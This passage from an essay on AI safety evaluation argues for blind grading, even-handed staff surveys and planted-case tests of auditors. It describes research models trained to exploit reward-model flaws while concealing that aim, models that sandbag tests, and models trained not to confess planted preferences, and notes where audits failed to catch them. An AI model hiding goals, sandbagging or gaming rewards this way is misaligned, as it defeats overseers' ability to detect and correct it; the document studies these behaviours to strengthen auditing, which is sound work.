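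*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* suggests that reviewers settle their view of the remaining risk before they read the developer's. Ideally, they would also decide for themselves which parts of the argument are weakest. This is meant to prevent anchoring. A dated estimate also lets outsiders see how far the reviewer moved. METR's agreement that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk would be more informative if METR had recorded its own estimate before reading Anthropic's report.

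### The staff survey with everybody questioned

Anthropic's survey about Opus 4.6 shows what the rule on follow-up would change. Of the 16 employees, five gave an answer that implied a higher risk, and Anthropic questioned only those five. Suppose that any answer, high or low, has a 20% chance of being reversed when someone asks about it. The 20% is an assumption chosen for the arithmetic. Questioning only the five leaves, on average,

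5 × 0.8 = 4

high-risk answers. Questioning all 16 also turns up some mistakes among the other eleven:

5 × 0.8 + 11 × 0.2 = 6.2

The same 20% rate of misunderstanding therefore lowers the count from 5 to 4 if the company questions selectively, and raises it to 6.2 if the company questions even-handedly. If the chance of a reversal is r, selective questioning leaves 5 − 5r high-risk answers and even-handed questioning leaves 5 + 6r, so the direction of each change is the same for any r above zero.

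But the two groups may not be equally likely to reverse, because someone who gives an unusual answer may well be the one who misread the question. In the real survey, four of the five ended up giving a reassuring answer, which would happen less than 1% of the time if each had a 20% chance of reversing. The question may have confused nearly everyone, in which case some of the eleven had probably misread it too. Alternatively, high answers may have been much more likely to be mistakes, or the conversations may have swayed people. Anthropic could have learned more about which explanation was right by asking the eleven as well.

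If Anthropic's reading was right, questioning the high and low answers alike would have changed the result little. If 80% of the high answers and 5% of the low ones would reverse when questioned, questioning only the high answers leaves 1 high-risk answer, while questioning all of them leaves an expected 1.55.

In the next survey, about Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked 18 people and did not follow up with any of them. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Treating everyone alike was an improvement on the previous survey, in which Anthropic had questioned only the people who gave high-risk answers. But Anthropic said it suspected the numbers would fall after a clarifying conversation, as they had the last time.

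Anthropic had the same problem with its staff's early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself. It followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real, but smaller than people had first thought or of a different kind. It acknowledged some selection bias, because it had focused on positive claims. To balance this, it could have checked a sample of advances that staff credited to people, in case the model had done more than anyone noticed.

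### Planted cases for the evaluators

A careful protocol does not show whether the evaluators can find a danger. Researchers can test this by planting a fault in a model and asking people to look for it, as LIGO's leaders did with fake signals.

Samuel Marks and colleagues tested a blind AI safety judgment in 2025. One team trained a language model to exploit known flaws in the system that scores models' answers during training, and not to reveal this aim. Four other teams investigated the model without being told the aim, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that success depended heavily on seeing samples of the training data, and that the team without them failed. With four teams and one model, the share of such teams that would succeed could be anywhere from 19% to 99%. The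 exercise is more useful as evidence about the effect of access, which companies restrict.

A later exercise dealt with sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Sandbagging threatens thresholds because a capable model could pass as a weak one. One team of auditors examined ten specially trained models, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that questioning the models without looking inside them was not enough to identify the sandbaggers. Several other techniques looked promising, but the researchers explored them only after the game, when everyone knew the answers. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) acknowledges that a team can't repeat the game once it knows the answers, and that ten models and one team cannot give a reliable detection rate.

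AI auditors can start afresh as often as researchers like. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a secret preference for Russia's interests or praise reserved for Anthropic's researchers, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and had ten guesses per attempt. It named the right behaviour in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary conversation and in 58% with the best tool. The success rate also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged across tools, it ranged from 22% for the hardest kind of model to 51% for the easiest. Nobody knows which kind is most like a real model whose fault was not planted, so even a good score would not carry over directly to real models.

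Every model had something to find, and the agent worked on that basis, so these results don't measure how often it raises false alarms, but there are signs that they could be a serious problem. One tool, which altered the models' internal workings to make them more honest, often led them to report faults they did not have. The agent then followed false leads, and its success rate fell to 22%.

*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) tests a blind AI auditor on both clean models and models with hidden traits. The auditor read 50 answers from a model and either described its hidden trait or concluded that it had none. When the models were instructed not to deny having a goal, the auditor cleared the ordinary Llama model only 8% of the time and a control model trained by a harmless teacher 18% of the time. It typically reported a made-up aim of keeping users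 engaged. With two other sets of instructions, it cleared the ordinary model about half the time.

An alarm from such an auditor means very little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model in ten has a hidden aim, and that the auditor raises an alarm for 60% of those and for 50% of clean ones. The chance that a model with an alarm really has a hidden aim is

(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.12

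which is hardly more than the 10% everyone started with. If the auditor raised an alarm for only 5% of clean models, the chance would be 57%.

A planted-case test for the people who review new models would therefore need a good number of both clean and faulty models, and the reviewers should not know how many there are of each. A reviewer who raised no false alarms on ten clean models could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 26%.

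### Difficulties, and how far the protocol can meet them

Graders may recognise the new model without a label, because models have habits of style and a new one is usually more capable. The custodian can remove some clues, and can give graders only the finished work when the criteria don't require the rest of the transcript. Afterwards, the graders can guess which transcripts came from the new model. With two models to choose between, 15 or more of 20 graders would guess correctly by chance only about 2% of the time. Such a result would not prove that the blinding had failed, since a grader may guess "new" because the work was good. But graders who recognised the model from its style before scoring can say so, and the evaluators can check whether leaving out their scores changes the result.

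Drawing out a model's full ability is harder to do blind, because it means trying something, looking at the result and trying again. Anthropic found a bug in its own tests that limited some models to a fifth of the text they could handle at once. It reran the tests for Opus 4.6, and the new scores did not change its earlier conclusions. A rule against any change would have forced it to keep the bug. The best solution is to keep some tasks as a holdout, which the engineers run only once, after improving the set-up on the rest. Sheshadri and colleagues partly did this by developing their tools on 12 of their 56 models, but their final results also cover the behaviours they had practised on.

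Dividing the tasks will still miss some abilities that appear only after engineers work on a particular task. If engineers later get a higher score without blinding, the company should count it and label it as unblinded. Adopting this cautious rule openly and in advance is better than leaving the choice to someone who has seen the score.

A company may also have only one candidate model and very little time. Blind grading is still possible with one candidate, because the other transcripts can come from older models and earlier versions of the same model. The lack of time is a harder problem. Outside researchers had so little time to test an early version of Mythos Preview that their results on automated research give only a lower limit on what the model can do. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case expected companies under commercial pressure to want a quicker review than theirs.

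Much of the work can happen before the model exists, including choosing the tests, writing the criteria and preparing the planted cases. Relabelling transcripts or sending eleven more messages to staff takes hours or days. Brundage and colleagues suggest combining slow, periodic reviews of a company's practices with quicker ones when it releases a model, and letting a finding lapse when its assumptions no longer hold. A quick review could then start from an argument that outsiders had already examined, but it could not replace months of work on a new argument.

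Thresholds are judgments too, and people can steer them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable definitions. Some companies had weakened their commitments without logging the changes. The thresholds rest on threat models, which describe how an AI model could cause harm, and these are no more settled. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report that researchers have not agreed on the best way to model these risks and that experts' probability estimates are hard to calibrate. A company can choose among several respectable threat models, much as a physicist can choose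 among data cuts.

Even a numerical threshold leaves choices about how to test whether it has been met. Anthropic's threshold includes AI doubling the pace of AI progress. To see whether progress had sped up, Anthropic divided the recent pace of improvement in its models by the earlier pace. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3 depending on where it placed the break between the two periods, so that choice alone could put the ratio above or below two. Anthropic published the whole range and gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not caused a doubling, including interviews with the researchers behind the advances, which were the evidence it could least substantiate in public. People who had not seen the ratio could have fixed the break beforehand and agreed on what evidence would show that AI was responsible.

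Blinding can stop people from moving a threshold once they know the score, provided that the company publishes the old threshold, the new one and the date of the change, but it cannot determine where the threshold belongs. It also helps if someone else has a say in setting the threshold. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own criteria instead of only checking those the company selected.

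Management can still overrule a blind finding, and may have good reasons to. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the policies used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who had the final decision or a veto. But a blind procedure can put the finding on record before anyone knows whether it is welcome. If a witness is present, a company that releases the model anyway has to explain why or risk the witness disclosing the finding.

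The agreement with the witness therefore matters as much as the blinding. METR's pilot report on four companies did not need any company's approval, unlike some of its earlier reports. Brundage and colleagues also propose sending the full, unredacted audit to the company's board, and in some cases to regulators, so that executives would not be the only people who knew what they had overruled.

Finally, people who evaluate AI safety may want to find danger. Many chose the work because they were worried, and dramatic findings attract more attention. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case deliberately set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the confirmation bias of the people who wrote the case. That approach is reasonable for a critic but a poor starting point for estimating risk, as Team B's forecasts showed. The protocol restrains these evaluators as it does the company's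 staff. A grader who does not know which transcripts came from the new model cannot single it out for harsher or more lenient grades. Including clean models among the planted cases also lets everyone see how often a worried evaluator raises a false alarm.
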